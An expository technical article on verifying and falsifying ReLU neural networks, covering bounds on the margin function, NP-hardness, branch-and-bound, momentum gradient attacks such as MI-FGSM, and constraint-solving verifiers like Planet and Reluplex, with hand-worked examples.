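# Falsification in neural network verification: searching for counterexamples alongside branch-and-bound

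## The verification problem and what an upper bound means

Neural network verification is the task of determining whether a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given set. Falsification is the search for an input in that set on which it does not. Both are in demand for two reasons. First, slight changes to an image can make a classifier change its answer (the altered images are called adversarial examples). Second, engineers would like to use networks in aircraft, cars and power grids, where a good score on test data is weak evidence of how a network will behave on untested inputs.

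Suppose the specification is written as a function that is negative exactly where the network fails. The network then meets the specification if and only if the function's minimum is not negative. Falsification and proof both tighten bounds on this minimum, falsification from above and proof from below.

### From a property to the sign of a minimum

Most of this work concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), gives the usual definition of these networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies ReLU to every entry, except that the last layer skips the ReLU and outputs the scores. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off,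 outputting 0. The activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off. The network is linear over the inputs that share a pattern, so the function as a whole is piecewise linear.

The allowed inputs for an image classifier are usually all the pictures in which no pixel differs from a correctly classified image by more than a small radius ε (epsilon). These pictures form a box around that image, with 784 dimensions if the image has 784 pixels.

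Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, turn the property into one number by adding layers to the network. If the property requires a weighted sum of the outputs to exceed a threshold, one more linear layer computes the sum minus the threshold. For a classifier, this is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If several inequalities must hold together, as when the correct class has to beat nine rivals, further layers take the smallest of the differences; if any one is enough, they take the largest. The result is still a piecewise linear network, now with a single output f(x), called the margin function. The property holds at x exactly when f(x) is at or above 0.

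Properties can also concern inputs other than images. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried their verifier on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires the score for the advice "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower than one's own. For this property, f(x) is 1500 minus that score.

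Let f* = min f(x) be the smallest value of f over the allowed set. The property holds on the whole set exactly when f* ≥ 0, and an allowed input with f(x) < 0 is a counterexample. Verification requires only the sign of f*, but a positive value also measures the margin by which the property holds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input, three ReLUs and one output, and its allowed set is the interval from −1 to 1:

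f(x) = b + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5)

Changing the constant b raises or lowers the whole curve without altering its shape. Two settings of b are enough to show most of what can happen.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) with b = 0.4 | f(x) with b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
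| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Between these points f is linear. It falls as x goes from −1 to 0, climbs from 0 to 0.5, then falls twice as steeply from 0.5 to 1. A line segment is lowest at one of its ends, so the minimum f* is one of the values in the table. For both values of b it occurs at x = 1. With b = 0.4 the minimum is −0.1, so the network violates the property, and with b = 0.7 it is 0.2, so the property holds.

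The dip at x = 0 is a local minimum, lower than everything near it but not the lowest point overall. A search that starts anywhere to the left of x = 0.5 and takes small downhill steps ends there. With b = 0.4, it returns the value 0.4 and misses the violation, because f is negative only to the right of x = 0.95.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and three outcomes

The value f(x) at any allowed input x is an upper bound on f*, because f* is the smallest value f takes on the allowed inputs. The input can be a random draw, the end point of a gradient search or a guess, and for this reason Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that heuristics are good enough for finding upper bounds. The input must be inside the allowed set, though, and the value must come from the actual network, not a simplified model of it. With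 b = 0.4, the input −1 gives an upper bound of 1.4, the input 0 lowers it to 0.4, and the input 1 lowers it to −0.1, which is f* itself.

A lower bound must hold for every allowed input, so no number of samples can establish one. With b = 0.4, the counterexamples fill one fortieth of the interval. A hundred random draws miss them all about 8% of the time, leaving the tester with no sign that anything is wrong. Random sampling does much worse in higher dimensions. If each of ten inputs had to fall within one fortieth of its range, only about one random draw in 10^16 would succeed. Gradient descent is far better at finding low values, but it does not show whether the minimum it reaches is the global one.

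So a lower bound needs an argument. A crude argument for the example bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never below 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is never above 0.5 on this interval, so f(x) is at least b − 1.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs. This bound is loose because no single x gives all three terms their worst values. For b = 0.7, the bound is −0.8, while the true minimum is 0.2.

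An upper bound and a lower bound together leave three possible outcomes:

- The upper bound is below 0. The property fails, and the input behind the bound is a counterexample.
- The lower bound is at or above 0. This proves the property.
- The lower bound is below 0 and the upper bound is not. The answer is unknown.

(An upper bound below 0 and a lower bound at or above 0 cannot occur together, since f* lies between them. A tool that produced both would have a bug.)

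Suppose a search stops at x = 0 and the only lower bound is the crude one. The bounds are −1.1 and 0.4 when b = 0.4, and −0.8 and 0.7 when b = 0.7. Both results are unknown, and we can't tell from the bounds that one network violates the property and the other satisfies it. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is 1.5 in both cases. Narrowing the gap is useful only if one of the bounds crosses 0. For example, bounds of 3 and 40 settle the question despite their wide gap, but bounds of −0.001 and 0.001 do not.

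Given enough time, a complete verifier resolves every unknown case, but an incomplete one may never do so. Over a whole test set, the unknown cases leave a range of possible values for the share of robust inputs. Attacks overestimate this share and proofs underestimate it, which Li and colleagues describe as approaching the same goal from two sides. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) argue that lower bounds from relaxations do not on their own show how far they lie from f*. A good upper bound supplies that information, because f* cannot exceed the lower bound by more than the gap between the two bounds.

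### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by confirming that the input lies in the allowed set, running the network once and looking at the sign of f. This check is valid even if the program that found the counterexample is full of errors. A bare claim that no counterexample exists comes with nothing so easy to test, so accepting it requires much more trust in the program. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier has to prove that there are no counterexamples, "and not simply that none could be found".

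The difference has caused trouble in practice. The benchmark *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains properties with hidden counterexamples, so that any verifier that declares one of them proved is wrong. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The report on the field's competition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), explains the need for such a benchmark. Hard instances usually come without a known correct answer, so when no verifier can falsify a property it is difficult to say whether a claimed proof is sound. (Competition results use "SAT" for a violated property, because the constraints that describe a counterexample are satisfiable, and "UNSAT" for one that holds.)

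### Why no method is fast on every network

One-sided evidence of this kind defines the complexity class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is in NP. It is also NP-complete, meaning every other problem in NP translates into it, so it is as hard as any of them.

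Katz and colleagues presented the result for ReLU networks using a translation from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause has at least one true alternative out of three. The network's inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for the negation of x. For a clause with alternatives p, q and r, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. If the property to verify is that the sum is always less than the number of clauses, a counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for finding counterexamples would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows how to do.

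Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two faults in the original proof and repaired both. The proof never bounds the number of digits a counterexample may need, and without such a bound the check may not be quick. Its device for forcing inputs close to 0 or 1 also fails, because it requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a tiny ε, and x = 0.5 passes that test just as x = 0 does. To establish the missing bound, they guess which linear piece each ReLU is on instead of guessing an input. For a fixed activation pattern everything is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input, or establishes that there is none, in polynomial time. The difficulty is in choosing the pattern, since n ReLUs can have up to 2^n of them, which is about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs of a collision-avoidance network. The running example has eight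 conceivable patterns, but only three occupy any length of the interval, one for each straight stretch of f.

Later results showed that most of the obvious ways to simplify the problem leave it hard. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it remains hard for any input set that contains an open region. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether the hardness depends on exactly tuned weights. The paper proved that, under a standard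 assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even when random noise of size 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias.

These worst-case results rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. They do not show that trained networks are typically hard to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. A lucky guess at an input can quickly settle a hard instance if the property is false, but no such guess helps if the property is true, and complexity theorists do not expect every true property to have a short proof.

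### Relaxation and branch-and-bound

Lower bounds mostly come from relaxations. A relaxation replaces the network with an easier problem that permits everything the real network can do and some things it cannot. The minimum of the easier problem cannot exceed the true minimum, so it is a valid lower bound. The crude term-by-term argument above was a relaxation, since it set each ReLU to its worst value without regard to the others. Better relaxations concentrate on the unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the allowed set. The verifier Planet, by Rüdiger Ehlers, confines each of these to a triangle of permitted values. A negative relaxed minimum may come from a real counterexample or only from behaviour the real network cannot produce, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the minimum alone.

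Branch-and-bound reduces that looseness by splitting the problem into subproblems. It either divides the set of inputs or treats the "on" and "off" states of an unstable ReLU as separate cases, then computes lower and upper bounds for each subproblem. Relaxations usually get tighter as the restrictions accumulate. The search discards any subproblem whose lower bound is at least 0, since it cannot contain a counterexample, and keeps the others for further splitting. It also tracks the incumbent, the lowest value of f found so far, and stops as soon as that falls below 0. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, nothing is left to relax, so the process ends, though possibly after an astronomical number of splits. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of this scheme.

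### Where the words "upper" and "lower" mislead

Papers on attacks usually maximise a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, which swaps the roles of upper and lower bounds. Any input then gives a lower bound on the greatest loss, and only a proof gives an upper bound. Some verification papers also maximise. Soltanalian counts a network as safe if its output g(x) never exceeds a threshold τ; setting f(x) = τ − g(x) turns this back into minimisation. When in doubt, it is best to check whether a bound comes from a single input or from an argument about all inputs.

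The translation is not always exact. With two classes, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, always falls as the margin rises, so the input with the greatest loss also has the smallest margin. But with more classes, the loss depends on the scores of all the rival classes, and the input with the greatest loss may not have the smallest margin. Sign errors also appear in specialist papers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) uses minimisation but says the search stops when the incumbent becomes positive, which should be "negative" under the paper's own convention.

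The other confusion comes from bounds on values inside the network. Verifiers compute a lower and an upper limit for the input of each ReLU, which Bunel and colleagues call intermediate bounds. In the running example, the input of the third ReLU is x − 0.5, with limits −1.5 and 0.5. Neither number is a bound on f*. The verifier uses these limits to identify the unstable ReLUs (all three, in this case) and to build the relaxation, and the crude lower bound above used the 0.5. An upper limit on a neuron is proved for every allowed input, whereas an upper bound on f* may rest on a single input. De Palma and colleagues note that a verifier has to run a bounding method separately for each neuron, which can easily become the slowest part of the computation. A paper that reports tighter upper bounds on neurons has therefore found a way to raise the lower bound on f*, which helps to prove the property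 but does not by itself produce a counterexample.

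## Dong et al.: gradient attacks with momentum

A gradient attack starts at an allowed input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the network's answer worse. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each input). Because a gradient attack takes so little compute, verifiers commonly run one before attempting a proof.

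Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) designed the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), presented in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, mainly to fool image classifiers whose weights the attacker cannot see. The verifier OVAL later adopted it for networks whose weights are fully known. Evidence that the attack works well when the weights are hidden does not necessarily show that it works well when they are known.

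### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out that this step would exactly maximize the loss if the loss were linear over the whole box. The maximum would then be at the corner where each pixel has moved as far as possible in the direction that increases the loss.

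A real network is linear only over small regions, so one long step can miss the counterexamples. When Dong and colleagues enlarged ε, the success rate of FGSM eventually fell, even though a larger box contains every counterexample in a smaller one.

The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)))

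The clip operation moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. PGD, as the term is used for attacks, is I-FGSM started from a random point in the box instead of the original image. Kurakin and colleagues find the name confusing, since "projected gradient descent" already meant a more general optimisation method and I-FGSM projects in the same way. The random start makes it worthwhile to repeat the attack, because each restart of PGD explores a different part of the box, whereas I-FGSM always follows the same path from the same image.

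### Adding momentum

MI-FGSM keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps according to the sign of that total. It starts with g_0 = 0 at the original image, then repeats two updates:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to each step. With μ = 0, nothing carries over and the method reduces to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the value Dong and colleagues used, the total is a plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

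The denominator is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the size of the gradient varies from one iteration to the next. Suppose an image has two pixels, the first gradient is (0.3, 0.1) and the second is (0.002, −0.002). Without normalisation and with μ = 1, the total after two steps is (0.302, 0.098), and the second gradient has had no effect on the direction. With normalisation the two gradients become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.5), their sum is (1.25, −0.25), and the second pixel changes direction. (For μ = 0 normalisation makes no difference, since the sign function discards the size anyway.)

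The step size is α = ε/T, so no pixel can move further than ε in T steps. A search that starts at the centre of the box therefore stays inside it without clipping. The rule suits only searches that start there, because one that starts near an edge may need to move a pixel by up to 2ε to reach the opposite edge, and it also needs clipping.

### From the loss to the margin function

A verifier needs low values of f, so it can put f in place of the loss and reverse the direction of the step:

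g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇f(x_t) / ‖∇f(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t − α · sign(g_{t+1}))

MI-FGSM as published returns only the last input, x_T. Since every f(x_t) is an upper bound on f*, it is better for a verifier to keep the lowest value found and stop as soon as one is negative.

Following the gradient of f also avoids the mismatch between cross-entropy and the margin when there are more than two classes. This gradient depends only on the correct class and whichever rival class is currently closest, so it changes direction abruptly when a different rival becomes the closest.

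### Descent on the running example

Take the network from the previous section with b = 0.4:

f(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The curve has a valley at 0, a hump at 0.5 and its minimum at 1. Plain descent from x = 0.2 in steps of 0.05 moves left and stops at 0 after four steps, with an upper bound of 0.4. Descent from x = 0.7 moves right and reaches the counterexample at x = 1 after six steps.

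Descent with small steps finds a counterexample only if it starts to the right of the hump. A uniform random start does so one time in four, so ten restarts all fail with probability 0.75^10, about 5.6%. Without descent, a random sample hits a counterexample one time in forty, so ten samples all miss about 78% of the time.

The original MI-FGSM would do badly here. It starts at the centre of the box, x = 0, which is the bottom of the wrong valley. Software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves.

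Momentum can help from other starting points. Suppose the search starts at x = −1 with μ = 1 and steps of 0.1. The ten steps to x = 0 all push to the right, and the total grows to 10. The climb from 0 to 0.5 adds only five pushes to the left, so the search crosses the hump and continues to x = 1. With μ = 0.5, the total never reaches 2, and the search turns back almost immediately after x = 0. From x = 0.2, even μ = 1 fails, and the search swings between about −0.2 and 0.2.

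With μ = 1 and small steps, about half of starting points succeed, compared with a quarter for plain descent. These fractions depend on the shape of the curve. If the hump were twice as wide, momentum from x = −1 would run out at the top.

### What the ImageNet experiment measured

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all of their models classified correctly. Four of the models were trained normally, and three were trained adversarially, on data that included attacked images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives the share of images misclassified when the attack used the gradients of the Inception v3 model.

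| Model that receives the altered images | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the model attacked) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

The first row is the white-box case, in which the attacker has full access to the model. In the other rows, which are black-box, the attacker prepares the images on one model and hopes they transfer to another. Momentum more than doubles the iterative attack's success rate on Inception v4 but makes no difference on Inception v3, the model used to prepare the images. The white-box results for the other three ordinary models are just as close (99.9% for both attacks on Inception v4, and 99.5% with momentum against 99.6% without on Inception-ResNet v2). Dong and colleagues write in their introduction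 that momentum raises success rates in both settings, but these white-box results show no gain.

I-FGSM's success rate was already at or near 100%, so momentum had almost no room to improve it. The experiment also records only whether an image fools the model, not how far below zero the margin goes. It allows changes several times larger than is usual in verification, where a common limit is 2 or 8 on the same scale. It therefore provides no evidence that momentum gives tighter upper bounds on f*.

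Dong and colleagues suggest that MI-FGSM transfers better because different models learn similar decision boundaries, apart from exceptional regions peculiar to each model. I-FGSM easily falls into such a region and produces an image that fools only the model it was made for. In their tests, I-FGSM transferred worse with more iterations, while MI-FGSM kept fooling other models at a high rate. Successive steps of MI-FGSM also pointed in more similar directions, which they think helps it escape these regions. Counterexample search in verification doesn't need to avoid them, because a counterexample only has to work on the network being checked.

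The competition record has the same limitation. MI-FGSM won both attack tracks of Google Brain's 2017 contest. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers used each attack to alter images and then gave those images to every submitted defence, so the contest rewarded transfer.

### A closer comparison

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared attacks that had full access to the models, using models resistant enough to show differences between attacks. They ran PGD with and without momentum on 43 defended models, with three step sizes and three objectives. For each objective, PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 gave the lowest accuracy under attack more often than any of the other five combinations of momentum and step size.

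That is some evidence for momentum in the white-box setting, though it is not a test of MI-FGSM. Croce and Hein's version adds a quarter of the previous displacement to three quarters of the new step, whereas MI-FGSM accumulates gradients before taking the sign. Their summary doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from momentum.

The choice of objective and the step-size schedule had clearer effects. With momentum and a step of ε/4, average attacked accuracy was 54.84% when the attack followed cross-entropy and 50.42% when it followed the margin (lower is better for the attacker). Croce and Hein's own attack, Auto-PGD, keeps the momentum term but halves the step size when progress stalls and returns to the best point found so far. It reached 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin. Changing the objective from cross-entropy to the margin thus lowered accuracy by more than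 four percentage points, and adapting the step size lowered it by about one. On a smaller set of models, Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, and it tended to level off at a suboptimal loss whichever size they chose.

Theory does not settle the question either. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) analyses the convergence of momentum attacks, but it assumes that the loss is concave, so that any local maximum is also the global one. The equivalent assumption for minimising f is that f is convex, which does not hold even for the running example with three ReLUs.

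### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A failed attack leaves the sign of f* unknown. In the running example, we can calculate that the probability that ten restarts all fail is 5.6%, but only because we know the shape of f. For a real network, nobody knows what fraction of starting points leads to a counterexample, so we can't convert a number of failures into a level of confidence.

Local minima are one cause of failure, and flat regions are another. Consider h(x) = 0.4 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.95) on the interval from −1 to 1. Its minimum is −0.1 at x = 1, as in the running example, but it is flat to the left of 0.95, so gradient descent succeeds from one random start in forty instead of one in four.

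Flat regions are one form of gradient masking, which Kurakin and colleagues define as making the gradient useless without substantially moving the decision boundaries. The gradient may be undefined, zero almost everywhere, or pointing the wrong way. Some defences are designed to mask gradients, and adversarial training can do it by accident. Either way, the attack fails more often even though the counterexamples still exist.

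Croce and Hein show that rescaling a classifier's scores can be enough to make PGD on cross-entropy fail. Multiplying all the scores by a large positive constant changes none of the classifier's decisions and leaves the sign of f unchanged at every input. But it pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, and the gradient of cross-entropy then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. They found a published model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero. PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective against this model, but it found many more counterexamples when they divided the scores by a constant.

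An attack that follows f directly avoids this problem, because f is computed without the probabilities. However, Croce and Hein warn that extreme enough rescaling could in principle also mask the gradient of the margin.

They also measured how often failed attacks had misled researchers. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed on many images that had counterexamples.

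### MI-FGSM inside a verifier

OVAL is a branch-and-bound verifier developed at the University of Oxford. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists its three components: a rule for splitting the problem, an algorithm for lower bounds, and a search for counterexamples. The search is MI-FGSM, which the OVAL team adapted from image classification to general properties.

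In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) used OVAL to run the attack repeatedly on each property with a variety of settings. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports that each run has up to 500 steps and that OVAL draws the step size, its decay rate and the momentum μ at random. Some runs start from random points and others from inputs derived from the relaxation. OVAL abandons a run when success looks unlikely.

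The running example shows why varied settings can help. From x = −0.2, plain descent in steps of 0.05 stops at 0. A step of 0.8 lands at 0.6, beyond the hump, and the next one ends at the counterexample at x = 1. But from x = 0.2, steps of 0.8 alternate forever between −0.6 and 0.2. No step size or value of μ is best for every starting point. OVAL draws the settings at random, so it doesn't depend on momentum being better in general.

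In the 2022 experiments, MI-FGSM found no counterexample for 66.39% of test images on average, using CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify and pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. OVAL proved the property for 61.97% of the test images. For the remaining 4.42%, OVAL had neither a counterexample nor a proof when it stopped, after at most 1,800 seconds per image.

Recent work mostly runs a quick PGD attack first. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), OVAL begins with ten steps of PGD on the smallest score difference, from one random starting point, and uses repeated 500-step MI-FGSM only inside branch-and-bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also tries quick lower bounds and a PGD attack before OVAL starts to split the problem. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, also has a PGD stage.

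Not every verifier uses gradients to search for counterexamples, though. NNV, as its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and turns to proof methods if none violates the property. Masked gradients cannot mislead a search that only evaluates the network, but sampling can easily miss counterexamples when the input has many dimensions.

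## Ehlers's Planet: counterexamples from constraint solving

A counterexample can also be described as the solution to a set of constraints: the input lies in the allowed set, each layer's values follow from those of the layer before, and f is at or below 0. The verifier Planet searches for such a solution without following any gradient. If it finds one, the input part of the solution is a counterexample. If it establishes that no solution exists, the property holds. (Linear constraints cannot express "strictly below 0", so a solution with f exactly 0 needs a further check.)

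*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, which is designed around the fact that the ReLUs are the only difficult part. Without them, every constraint would be linear, and solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) could settle the question quickly. Planet first replaces the unstable ReLUs with linear inequalities, then restores them one at a time by fixing each as on or off.

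### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Planet places three conditions on the output r:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

On a plot of r against z, the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The boundary of the last inequality is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), so the three conditions together enclose a triangle.

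This triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU with these limits. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and linear constraints can only describe convex sets. All three corners of the triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle.

The error is greatest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). This error shrinks as either limit approaches 0, so tighter limits make the approximation more accurate. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet first computes rough limits by interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of each layer to get limits for the next. It then tightens these limits with linear programs.

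### A spurious counterexample

In the running example with b = 0.4, the input of the third ReLU is x − 0.5, with limits −1.5 and 0.5. The top edge of its triangle is

r ≤ 0.5 (x − 0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.25(x + 1)

The other two ReLUs enter f with a plus sign, so minimisation pushes their outputs down to the lower edges of their triangles, where they equal ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) exactly. Their sum is |x|. The third ReLU enters with a factor of −3, so minimisation pushes its output up to the top edge. The relaxed problem is therefore to minimise

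0.4 + |x| − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.35 + |x| − 0.75x

The minimum is −0.35, at x = 0. This lower bound is much better than the −1.1 from the crude argument, but it is still below the true minimum of −0.1.

The solution at x = 0 looks like a counterexample, but it is called spurious because the real network outputs 0.4 there. The relaxation sets ReLU(−0.5) to 0.25 instead of 0, and multiplying that error by 3 gives the full difference of 0.75 between the relaxed and real outputs. In this relaxation, every x between −0.2 and 1 appears to violate the property. That range covers 60% of the interval, although real counterexamples occupy only 2.5% of it.

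With b = 0.7, the network has no counterexamples, but the relaxed minimum is −0.05, again at x = 0. The linear program's minimum is negative in both cases, so Planet has to search further.

Some of the error comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. The tightest convex relaxation of f as a whole would have the same minimum as f, but finding that relaxation is as hard as the original problem.

### Searching over on and off states

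Planet uses a SAT solver to choose the ReLU states. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. In Planet, each variable records whether one ReLU is on or off. Combining a SAT solver with a solver for arithmetic is called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT).

The search repeats the following steps:

1. The SAT solver fixes the state of another ReLU. "Off" means z ≤ 0 and r = 0, and "on" means z ≥ 0 and r = z. Both are linear, so the ReLU no longer needs its triangle.
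2. Planet works out which other states follow from the ones already fixed.
3. A linear program tests whether any solution remains, using exact constraints for the fixed ReLUs and triangles for the rest.
4. If none remains, Planet records the conflict as a new logical condition and the SAT solver backs up. Otherwise the search returns to step 1.

If a combination of ReLU phases is impossible, it stays impossible whatever the other ReLUs do, so Planet can discard every activation pattern that contains it without checking each one.

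The next table shows one possible run on the running example with b = 0.4. R1, R2 and R3 are ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 0.5).

| States fixed | States that follow | Result of the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Solutions remain, including the spurious one at x = 0 |
| R1 off, so x ≤ 0 | R2 on, R3 off | No solution, because f = 0.4 − x is at least 0.4 |
| R3 on, so x ≥ 0.5 | R1 on, R2 off | Solutions from x = 0.95 to x = 1, because f = 1.9 − 2x |

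The conflict in the second row involves three ReLU states, but R3 being off is enough to cause it. With R3 off, f is 0.4 + |x|, which is never negative, whatever the states of the other two ReLUs. Planet therefore learns that R3 must be on, and the last row follows from that.

Ehlers uses elastic filtering to find a smaller conflict of this kind. It allows the linear program to violate the fixed states at a penalty. Any state that is violated becomes compulsory, and the process repeats until no solution remains. The compulsory states are then enough to cause the conflict. In the example, the only way to bring f down to 0 is to violate "R3 off", so that state becomes compulsory first and the process ends immediately.

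Short conflicts make a large difference in bigger networks, because a conflict among five states eliminates one in 32 activation patterns, while a conflict among 40 eliminates only about one in a trillion.

With b = 0.7, the same search proves the property because neither state of R3 allows a counterexample. If R3 is off, f is at least 0.7, and if R3 is on, f = 2.2 − 2x, which is at least 0.2.

### When the counterexample is real

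Once every ReLU has a fixed state, no triangle relaxations remain and the linear program describes the network exactly. Any solution is therefore an actual input together with the values the network computes on it. The search finds the counterexample in the last row of the table this way, without running an adversarial attack.

Masked gradients don't affect this search. The mostly flat function from the previous section, h(x) = 0.4 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.95), is easy for Planet. If the ReLU is off, h is 0.4 everywhere. If it is on, h = 9.9 − 10x, and the linear program finds a solution between 0.99 and 1.

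Bunel and colleagues note that Planet returns a counterexample only after finding a complete assignment of states, and has no way to stop early with a promising input. Yet every linear program that has a solution supplies an allowed input, and running the network on that input would give an upper bound on f*. For example, x = 0 would give an upper bound of 0.4. Planet does not use these values, so it has no upper bound until it finds a counterexample.

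Rounding errors can also produce false counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues found this when they gave the same kind of constraints to a mixed-integer solver, which represents each state as a variable that is 0 or 1. Several versions stopped at solutions where f was 0, and some were invalid when checked. The version that minimised f and stopped only at a negative value avoided the problem.

### Reluplex and repair

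Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, is also an SMT solver but looks for counterexamples differently. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Throughout the search, it keeps a value for every variable, even when the values are inconsistent, and tries to fix the inconsistencies one by one.

Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between −2 and 2 and the output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The property is that y is always above −5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, but a counterexample needs y ≤ −5, so it sets the outputs of the two ReLUs to 1 and 4. The second ReLU now outputs 4 from an input of 0, so Reluplex changes that input to 4. The new input doesn't match x₁ and x₂, which are still 0, so Reluplex moves both to −2. But the first ReLU now has an input of −4 and an output of 1, so the repairs continue.

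If every contradiction disappears, the current values form a counterexample. Repairs can go on forever, though, so Reluplex splits a ReLU that has been repaired too often into its on and off cases. Bunel and colleagues regard the repair process, which has no equivalent in Planet, as a heuristic search for an upper bound below 0.

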